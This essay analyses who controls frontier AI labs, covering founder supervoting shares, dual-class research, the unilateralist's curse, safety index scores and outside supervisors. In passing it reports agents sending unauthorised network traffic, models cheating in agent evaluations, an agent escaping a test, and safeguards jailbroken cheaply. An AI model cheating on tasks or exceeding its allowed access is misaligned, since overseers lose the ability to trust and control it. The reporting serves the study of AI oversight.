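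Elon Musk changed Twitter's direction by buying the company for $44 billion. Many employees dreaded him, but the shareholders decided whether to sell. When Musk tried to withdraw, Twitter's directors sued to hold him to his offer of $54.20 a share, because directors selling an ordinary company for cash have to put the price first. The directors of a public benefit corporation could also consider what a buyer would do to its mission.

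Musk took over Twitter on 27 October 2022, dismissed the top executives at once and became the only director. A week later he laid off about half of the roughly 7,500 staff. In mid-November he gave the rest a day to commit to an "extremely hardcore" Twitter or leave with three months' pay. Anyone who didn't respond would lose their job, whereas in a usual buyout they would keep it. Musk told the BBC that about 1,500 people remained by April 2023, a cut of around 80%.

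Twitter kept working, with some failures, but its advertising revenue fell by about half. An owner who will accept that much damage can overrule almost any staff protest. Losing most of its staff would be harder for a frontier lab to survive, because Twitter already had a finished product and a lab has to keep building new models. If 80% of its researchers left, a lab could keep selling its current model for a while but would probably fall behind.

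### Palantir's founder shares

Palantir, a data-analysis company that works for armed forces and intelligence agencies, listed its shares in September 2020. Its three founders, Peter Thiel, Alex Karp and Stephen Cohen, hold Class F shares, whose number of votes adjusts so that the founders together normally have 49.999999% of the vote. They keep this power as long as they own at least 100 million shares of any class between them, which was about 5% of the company when it listed. A majority of the three decides how to cast the Class F votes.

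When Anthropic's plan was first reported, the headline of The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* compared it to Palantir's. In both companies, a special class of stock adjusts its votes automatically, so selling more stock does not dilute the founders' voting power, and a majority of the founders directs its votes. Both also separate the founders' voting power from the size of their financial stakes. Dario Amodei's 2% stake was one of the smallest held by any founder and chief executive taking a company public in recent decades, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*.

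Anthropic's founders have 50.1% of the votes, so they need no allies. The difference is tiny in practice, because Palantir's founders would be just 100 votes short of half if shareholders cast 10 billion. The powers attached to the votes matter much more. Palantir's founders can in effect choose the whole board, while at Anthropic the Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses the majority. Anthropic is closer in this way to the New York Times, which Lichtenberg also names as a model, because a family trust there holds most of the shares that elect about 70% of the directors. Unlike Anthropic's trustees, however, the family has a financial stake in the business.

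Founder shares carry extra votes that let founders settle conflicts with other shareholders, but they do little to settle conflicts with staff. In 2019, before Palantir went public, more than 200 of its employees signed a letter to Karp objecting to its work for the American immigration agency ICE. Palantir renewed the contract. Karp could refuse the employees' request without extra votes, and having them would not have stopped anyone from resigning.

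### Do companies do better when founders keep control?

Single cases can support almost any view of founder control. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, has collected data on American listings since 1980. Only 3 of the 53 technology companies that listed in 2014 had more than one class of share, against 15 of 31 in 2025. Ritter (2026), in *Initial Public Offerings*, also calculates the average return to someone who bought at the end of the first day's trading and held for up to three years:

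| Companies listed from 1980 to 2024 | Number | Average return | Return compared with similar companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology, dual-class | 309 | 42.7% | 18.6 points higher |
| Technology, single-class | 3,025 | 19.7% | 2.4 points lower |
| Other industries, dual-class | 615 | 22.9% | 12.1 points lower |
| Other industries, single-class | 5,304 | 17.0% | 13.8 points lower |

Dual-class technology companies did much better than single-class ones, while in other industries the gap nearly disappears once each company is compared with similar firms. A few big successes could account for much of the technology result. If ten of the 309 companies had each returned 500%, leaving them out would cut the average return from 42.7% to about 27%. Investors may also accept shares with weak voting rights only when the founders already look exceptional. The share structure would then be a sign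 of a good company rather than the cause of its success.

Three years is also too short to show what happens when founders stay in control for decades. In *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste (2022) followed companies that listed between 1980 and 2019. They matched 563 dual-class companies with single-class companies of similar size and profitability that had listed in the same industry within two years of them, then compared their Tobin's Q, roughly a company's market value divided by the value of its assets.

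At the end of their listing year, the dual-class companies had an average Tobin's Q of 3.20, compared with 2.81 for the matched single-class companies, a premium of about 14%. The premium disappeared after about five years and became a discount between seven and nine years after listing. The premium at listing was largest at companies that a relatively young founder still helped run. Many founders' share of the votes later exceeded their share of the profits by a wider margin, and companies where this gap grew lost more value.

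Cremers and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple sum:

The Tobin's Q of a dual-class company (its market value divided by the replacement cost of its assets) equals that of a similar single-class company, plus the value of protecting the founder's vision, minus the value lost to the founder's self-interest.

Suppose that at listing the protection adds 0.5 to the company's Q and the self-interest subtracts 0.1, so its Q is 0.4 higher than its partner's. If the protection later adds only 0.1 and the self-interest subtracts 0.3, its Q is 0.2 lower. These inputs are invented, but the results are close to the measured ones.

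Cremers and colleagues warn that the causation could run the other way. Companies that investors already value highly may find it easier to list with two classes of shares, and their valuations would then fade regardless of their voting structure. The timing is also uncertain, because in two of three further tests the discount appeared only after nine years. By then many of the original companies had failed or merged, so the later comparisons cover only survivors.

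### Should founders' extra votes expire?

Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel of Harvard Law School had predicted this decline. *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (Bebchuk and Kastiel, 2017) proposes that extra votes end after a fixed period, such as 10 or 15 years, unless shareholders with no ties to the founder vote to extend them. Its main example is Viacom, the media company that Sumner Redstone controlled. In 2016, when he was 93, a lawsuit alleged that he could no longer speak coherently. Public investors owned about 90% of the company but could do nothing. At Snap, the maker of Snapchat, the two founders were 26 and 28 when they obtained control for life.

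Founders with extra votes rarely give them up voluntarily, and Bebchuk and Kastiel explain why. Suppose a founder owns 10% of a company and values control at $150 million. If ending his extra votes would make the company worth $1 billion more, his shares would gain only $100 million, so he refuses. Consistent with this, Cremers and colleagues found that only about a fifth of dual-class companies merged their share classes within ten years of listing.

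Anthropic's founders together own roughly a tenth of the company, so by this logic they would give up their special vote only if that raised the company's value by more than ten times what control is worth to them. Once they have given away 80% of their shares, as they have pledged, the increase would have to be more than fifty times what control is worth to them. The calculation changes if they care as much about the gains of the charities receiving the shares as about their own.

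Investors' groups have asked for a stricter rule than Bebchuk and Kastiel's. The Council of Institutional Investors wanted Nasdaq to require that extra votes end within seven years unless other shareholders extended them. R Street Institute's *Time-Based Sunsets and the Problem of Early Unifications of Dual-Class-Share Structures* (2019) called such a requirement extremely unwise. In *The Problem of Sunsets* (2019), Fisch and Solomon object that any fixed date is arbitrary and could create bad incentives. For example, a founder about to lose control might sell the company early or gamble on a project that pays off before the deadline.

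Zohar Goshen of Columbia Law School gives a more basic reply in *Against Mandatory Sunset for Dual Class Firms* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019). He compares a shareholder-controlled company to a safe truck, and a founder-controlled one to a motorcycle, which is riskier but better for some journeys. He cites research finding that the best 4% of listed companies account for the whole net gain of the American stock market over Treasury bills since 1926. Losing even a few visionary companies would therefore be expensive. He also argues that founders don't lose their vision on a schedule, and points to Steve Jobs, who produced the iPhone long after Apple had listed.

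Apple is an awkward example for Goshen, because Jobs had no special voting rights when he produced the iPhone. It shows that a good idea can come late, and that a leader can carry one out while ordinary shareholders have the power to replace the board. Goshen's stronger point is that investors can learn little about a particular founder from averages. Bebchuk and Kastiel's plan partly answers this by letting shareholders keep a founder who still seems worth keeping.

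Anthropic's founder share has no expiry date, but it lapses if too few founders remain. That rule and majority voting among the founders prevent a repeat of Viacom, where one very ill man held control. Neither safeguard prevents seven healthy founders from staying too long. A seven-year limit on the share would force a vote in November 2033, and a fifteen-year limit would force one in 2041.

None of this research measures whether a company kept to its mission. The economist Jeremy Siegel found that the cigarette maker Philip Morris gave shareholders the best return of any surviving member of the original S&P 500 between 1957 and 2003. To study missions, researchers would have to record what companies promised when they listed and check years later which promises they had kept, and could then compare founder-controlled companies with others. Google would count against founder control, because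 it dropped its weapons pledge while its founders held most of the votes.

### Are AI labs really different?

Idealism is common in technology companies, so these cases may apply even to AI labs many of whose staff joined out of concern about the risk from AI, as most of Anthropic's early staff did. Armstrong defended his ban on politics by saying that Coinbase had a mission of its own, and a DeepMind researcher told Nolan that colleagues had long taken pride in "doing AI for good". Sofia Liguori joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on electricity grids. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that she resigned in October 2026 over Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel. Biddle contrasts her with the researchers who have left other labs because they fear that AI may turn against humanity.

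Anthropic dropped its safety promise to pause in February 2026, but it is not known to have lost anything like the 5% of staff who left Coinbase over its ban on politics. If concern about risk made lab staff unusually hard to satisfy, Anthropic should have lost a larger share than Coinbase did. The comparison is rough, because Coinbase offered months of pay to those who left and Anthropic did not, and many Anthropic staff had shares still to vest. But it suggests that a shared concern about risk does not by itself make people leave, perhaps because many of them also think their lab should stay at the front of the field.

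AI labs differ from other technology firms in their reliance on a small group of top researchers, whose loss would hurt a lab far more than losing the same number of engineers hurt Twitter. Yet Google's staff won in 2018 and lost in 2026, even though AI researchers were far more expensive to replace by then. Scarcity gives people leverage only if enough of them act together and the company can accept their demands, and Turner, though hard to replace, could not stop the contract alone.

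The third claimed difference is that the harm would fall on outsiders. That was also true of Maven, since the people most at risk from a mistaken drone strike did not work for Google or own its shares. The worst outcomes that lab staff fear would kill everyone, including staff and shareholders. But a lab's 5,000 employees are fewer than one in a million of the people it might endanger, so nearly all of the harm would still fall on others.

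The clearer difference is that some of these harms would be permanent. Google's employees learned of Maven in March 2018, won a concession in June and saw the contract end the following year, so a slow protest still worked. Staff who learn that their lab has already published dangerous weights, or lost control of a model, cannot undo the harm by persuading managers to change course.

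## Is it safer for one person, a few or many to decide?

At Meta, xAI and DeepSeek, one man can outvote or replace anyone who disagrees with him. Anthropic's founders cast their special vote by majority, and the OpenAI Foundation's eleven directors appoint the board that oversees OpenAI's business. A group will catch some mistakes that one person would miss, which matters most when a mistake can't be undone. But a group may also be slower and block things that would have done good.

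### What one person can do that a group can't

One person deciding alone can at least be consistent. Majorities sometimes prefer plan A to B, B to C, and C to A, so a lab that always followed its majority might keep changing course, which is expensive when one training run takes up most of its chips.

One person can also act faster than a board, which has to meet before it can shut down an agent that has escaped from a test. But the decision is often the shortest part of the delay. *Who Can Say No?*, a paper on the control of frontier labs (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), recounts that OpenAI's engineers saw some of their agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but understood its significance only after an audit in July. A more powerful chief executive would not have shortened that delay unless he had known what the traffic meant.

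The best argument for letting one person decide is that he can give up profit. If Zuckerberg withheld a model that would have earned Meta $10 billion, no investor could replace him. A founder also doesn't want to die in a catastrophe, so he might stop in a real crisis when a large bureaucracy would carry on. But he would have to recognise the crisis, and he might accept a risk that most of the people he endangers would refuse.

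The same freedom lets a controlling founder ignore a correct warning. A commentary in Fortune (2026) on the Musk trial objects to any system in which safety depends on "whether the right individual has good judgment on a particular Tuesday". Nobody inside the company can make the founder reverse a bad decision or remove him for it. Courts and regulators can still punish him, but usually after the harm has occurred.

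A sole decision-maker will also have a successor. Altman testified that Musk had wanted control of OpenAI to pass to his children, who might not have shared his views on AI. If each person who holds such power has a 10% chance of being reckless, the chance that at least one of three successive holders is reckless is 27% (1 − 0.9³). A board can also choose a reckless chief executive, but it can dismiss him.

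### Is a gamble worth taking?

When one person decides, both very good and very bad policies are more likely, because nobody pulls an unusual leader back towards the average. Whether that is an advantage depends on how well an average policy would turn out.

Suppose we could score a lab's safety policy, and the lab avoided disaster only if its score was above a certain line. Individual leaders' scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. If five independent leaders averaged their views, the standard deviation would fall to about 0.45 (1 ÷ √5). The chances of avoiding disaster are then:

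| Average policy | One leader | Five leaders who average their views |
|---|---|---|
| One point above the line | 84% | 99% |
| One point below the line | 16% | 1% |

A single powerful leader might turn out to be exceptional, so people who think the labs are heading for disaster have a reason to prefer one leader to a group. Those who think the usual course is tolerable should prefer the group. If both cases are equally likely, the two arrangements are equal, at 50%.

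But a lab acting alone usually has more power to do harm than to do good. A reckless leader can publish dangerous weights without anyone's help, but a careful leader who stops training can't make rivals stop too. Suppose rivals carry on, so that an exceptional policy prevents the disaster only one time in four. If both cases are still equally likely, one leader's chance of avoiding disaster falls to 44%, while the group's stays just under 50%.

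The argument also assumes that the people who gain sole control of labs are typical. They may well be more comfortable with risk than most people, or more confident that they can manage it, since someone who thought the technology too dangerous would probably not have founded a lab to build it. In that case, individual control would make decisions less safe on average as well as more variable. On balance, these two points make the gamble unattractive, except to someone who is already very pessimistic.

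### Five judges and a dangerous model

The voting rule matters as much as the number of people. Suppose a judge wrongly favours releasing a dangerous model 20% of the time, and wrongly opposes releasing a good one equally often. If five such judges make their mistakes independently, the results are:

| Who can approve a release | Dangerous model gets out | Lab blocks a good model |
|---|---|---|
| One judge alone | 20% | 20% |
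| Any one of the five | 67% | 0.03% |
| A majority of the five | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| All five together | 0.03% | 67% |

The 67% is the chance that at least one of the five judges is wrong, or 1 − 0.8⁵. Requiring all five to agree almost eliminates dangerous releases, but it blocks about two-thirds of good models. If one proposed release in ten is dangerous, unanimity does better than a majority only when releasing a dangerous model is more than 96 times as harmful as blocking a good one. A model that could help somebody start a pandemic might easily be that harmful, but one that might give bad tax advice would not be. A lab could therefore reasonably require a majority for ordinary releases and unanimity for those it could never reverse.

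Real judges' mistakes aren't independent, because they read the same test reports and many have worked together for years. If all five share a single judgement half the time, with a 20% chance of being wrong, and judge independently otherwise, the majority's error rate rises from 5.8% to about 13% (0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 5.8%). Even the unanimous panel would release about 10% of dangerous models.

Adding more judges of the same kind can't bring the error rate below 10%, because they would all share the same mistake. Three fully independent judges deciding by majority would do almost as well as any number of such judges, with an error rate of 10.4%. Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI together largely because they agreed about safety, so a majority vote among them is probably a weaker check than their number suggests. An outsider with different information could strengthen that check more than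 an eighth founder would.

### When any one of them can act

The 67% is an example of the unilateralist's curse. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group of people who all want the common good and can each take some action alone. If each person acts on their own estimate of the action's value, the most optimistic person decides for everybody, and the most optimistic estimate is usually too high. This can happen even if nobody is selfish or generally biased towards action.

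In their model, an action has a true value, and each person estimates it with a random error whose standard deviation is one unit. If the action is harmful, with a value of −1, one person will go ahead about 16% of the time. If four people can act, the chance that at least one does is about 50%.

Frontier labs are in this position with one another. Suppose six labs each have a similar dangerous model and decide separately whether to release it. If one person with the same 20% error rate decides at each lab, the chance that at least one lab releases it is 74%. If each lab instead follows the majority of a panel of five independent judges, the chance falls to 30%. The panels help a great deal, but 30% is still higher than the 20% error rate of a single judge.

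Bostrom and colleagues suggest remedies such as sharing information or having each person demand stronger evidence before acting alone. In one version of their model, two people do best if each acts only when they estimate the action's value at 0.54 units or more. For four people, the threshold is one unit. The group could also agree to let one person decide, for example the tallest. This removes the group's bias towards action but not that person's own errors. A majority vote does better, and in a group of five its results come close to those of someone who knew the action's true value.

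A group that votes must first decide who can take part. The simplest rule is to give a vote to everyone able to act, but that leaves out people who could have gained the ability and chose not to because they thought the action harmful. For example, a vote among frontier labs would leave out researchers who refused to build frontier AI. Bostrom and colleagues also consider giving a vote to everyone the action would affect, and excluding anyone who plans to ignore the result.

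Vetoes produce the opposite error. If any one of five people can block a good action, as any permanent member of the UN Security Council can block a resolution, the most pessimistic person decides. A lab that gave its safety team, its board and an outside inspector a veto each would therefore block more of the good models as well as more of the dangerous ones.

The main objection to discouraging people from acting alone is that some who did so were right. Most officials with access to the Pentagon Papers, a secret American history of the Vietnam War, presumably thought it wrong to leak them, but Daniel Ellsberg leaked them anyway. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successes like his may be easier to remember than failures, and that people in the past may have deferred to authority too much for other reasons. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online response, argues that the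 curse does more good than harm, and that people tend to mention it when they want to stop someone else.

Whether one person at an AI lab should be able to act alone depends partly on whether others can correct the action. Colleagues can investigate an employee's false alarm and say that it was false, but nobody can recall model weights that a lab was wrong to publish. The case for letting individuals act alone is therefore much stronger for whistleblowers than for people releasing models.

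### Do labs under one person's control score worse?

The broadest comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tries to reduce extreme risks from technology. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June, before Anthropic listed its shares. A score of 4.0 is an A and zero is an F.

| Lab | Score | Place out of nine | Who had control in June 2026 |
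|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 1st | A trust that could elect most directors |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2nd | A non-profit foundation |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 3rd | Alphabet, where two founders hold just over half the votes |
| Meta | 1.32 | 4th | Zuckerberg |
| xAI | 0.65 | 7th | Musk |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 8th | Liang |

The three labs that no single person controls score 2.32 on average, and the other three score 0.81. Six companies are too few to prove much. Even if control had nothing to do with safety, the three labs without a single controller would have a one in 20 chance of taking the top three places. The six companies could also be divided in many other ways, some of which would fit the scores just as well.

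Anthropic's founders cared about safety before they designed the trust, so their concern may explain both the structure and the score. DeepSeek's score may be lower partly because Chinese rules put less emphasis on voluntary public promises, and the experts relied mostly on public documents. The index is also slightly circular, since one of its 37 indicators is whether a company's legal structure puts safety ahead of profit. That matters little here, because the six labs stay in the same order even without the whole governance category.

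Changes in rank over time are harder to explain by who controls a lab. Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh, though neither company changed who was in charge. Meta had published a more detailed safety framework. For the first time, xAI had not returned the institute's survey, so part of its fall may reflect the missing response rather than worse practice.

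A lab's structure did not protect its most expensive promise, the commitment to pause, either. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped that commitment, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The labs are overseen respectively by a trust, a foundation, a parent company and a controlling founder, all of which allowed the change. None of the nine companies assessed scored higher than D+ on preparing for extreme risks from future systems.

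A test of the models themselves divides the labs differently, grouping Google with xAI. In July 2026 the research group FAR.AI measured how much an attacker would have to spend to get four models to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those on xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro were each broken for under $300.

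In December a new tracker found large differences in how models behave as agents, with open-weight models doing worst (Whitehead, 2026, *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*). Gray Swan, the security start-up behind the tracker, reports that Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of its runs and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in only 0.8%. Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, co-founded Gray Swan, so OpenAI's result should be treated with some caution. But two Google models were even further apart, with Gemini 4 Neon at 8.0% and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8%. The same people control both, so something other than who controls a model must explain most of that gap.

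### Publishing who can say no

Outsiders often can't tell who can stop a release. The Future of Life Institute says it is unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt one independently of the executives. OpenAI's leaders can override the internal group that advises them on safety. The experts also found that Meta's framework gives its board no power over releases, and that xAI's does not define who decides.

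Rosenbacke and colleagues want each lab to publish a map of these powers, including who can override whom. A good map would name a person and a date, give a number that others can check, and describe a stop that somebody has used or tested. A lab that has never stopped anything should say so. Labs could publish all this without slowing down or revealing what their models can do.

They also want labs to publish how long each new generation of models takes to build and how long an independent team takes to check it. If a lab builds a generation every four months and one team needs six months to check each, then after two years the lab will have built six and the team will have checked three. Publishing these figures would show the backlog growing, though not that any model was safe.

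Publishing the names of those who decide gives nobody new power, so Meta could truthfully name Zuckerberg and carry on as before. Naming people may also make them too cautious, like a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore judge how someone made a decision, not how it turned out. They disclose that three of the four work on tools for this kind of review, so they have a stake in the idea. Publishing the names is still worthwhile because nobody can assess a veto without knowing who holds it, and it takes little effort.

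### Trustees, staff votes and expiring shares

Independent trustees could supply the different judgement that a panel of founders lacks, and they don't gain financially from a release. But they may get all their information from the same managers, and would then repeat the managers' mistakes. They also answer to almost nobody. Fried and Reiter count only three companies that have given such trustees power over investors, and think that two of the three harmed their own mission. Letting investors remove trustees makes the trustees more accountable but less independent. Trustees would be more useful with their own technical staff, paid from a budget that the chief executive could not cut.

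Staff know more than trustees and there are many of them, which favours a staff vote, but they also own shares. Fried and Reiter list employees paid in equity among the people who push a company towards profit. Large groups make good decisions only if each member is right more often than not. Suppose the prospect of a higher share price raised each voter's chance of wrongly favouring a dangerous release from 20% to 60%. A majority vote of five staff would then approve the release 68% of the time, compared with 60% if one of them decided alone.

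Management also chooses who works at the lab, and could reduce the number of voters as AI takes over more of the work. Letting staff vote to delay a release until outsiders have reviewed it would avoid some of these problems. It would use what employees know without letting them approve a dangerous model for their own gain.

Putting an expiry date on founders' extra votes would deal with the founder who stays too long and the heir who should never have had control. But the power would pass to ordinary shareholders, who at Meta might replace a reckless founder or dismiss a careful one for giving up profit. It would also be slow, since even a seven-year limit would leave Anthropic's founders in control until late 2033. It would be better to end a founder's special votes when he dies, becomes incapable or tries to pass them on, since that solves the succession problem without waiting for a date.

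### An outsider who can stop the lab

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators the same access as employees. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that bank supervisors, whom Anthropic cites as a model, have much more than access. A bank can't stop its supervisors' pay, and the supervisors can move from questions to warnings to orders and eventually freeze a product. The paper proposes a similar supervisor for labs, paid from a pooled fund and able to stop certain training runs, releases and uses of agents.

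In the panel example, suppose a supervisor with a 20% error rate had to approve whatever the five judges passed. If the supervisor's mistakes were independent of the judges', the share of dangerous models released would fall from 5.8% to 1.2%, but the share of good models blocked would rise from 5.8% to about 25%. The supervisor's veto should therefore probably cover only the most dangerous models.

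A supervisor would also have to cover models that a lab never sells. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outsiders finished testing its model only after a period of broad internal use. A supervisor who looked only at releases would have been too late to prevent any harm the model did inside the company. Stix and colleagues propose a technical team to monitor how a lab uses its internal models and a board to decide which uses to allow. They address the proposal to the companies, so the lab would still be supervising itself unless outsiders sat on the board.

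Supervisors fail too. The Swiss regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years but never used the strongest of its broad powers before the bank collapsed in 2023. A lab's supervisor would depend on the lab for information and might hope to work there later. If the supervisor's power came only from a contract, a lab facing a very expensive halt to its work could withdraw or move the work elsewhere.

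A law would be harder to escape, but only within one country. Bostrom and colleagues warn that when people defer to national laws on a global matter, the unilateralist's curse reappears between nations. The country with the most favourable view of a dangerous model would be the most likely to allow it, however well other countries supervised their own labs.
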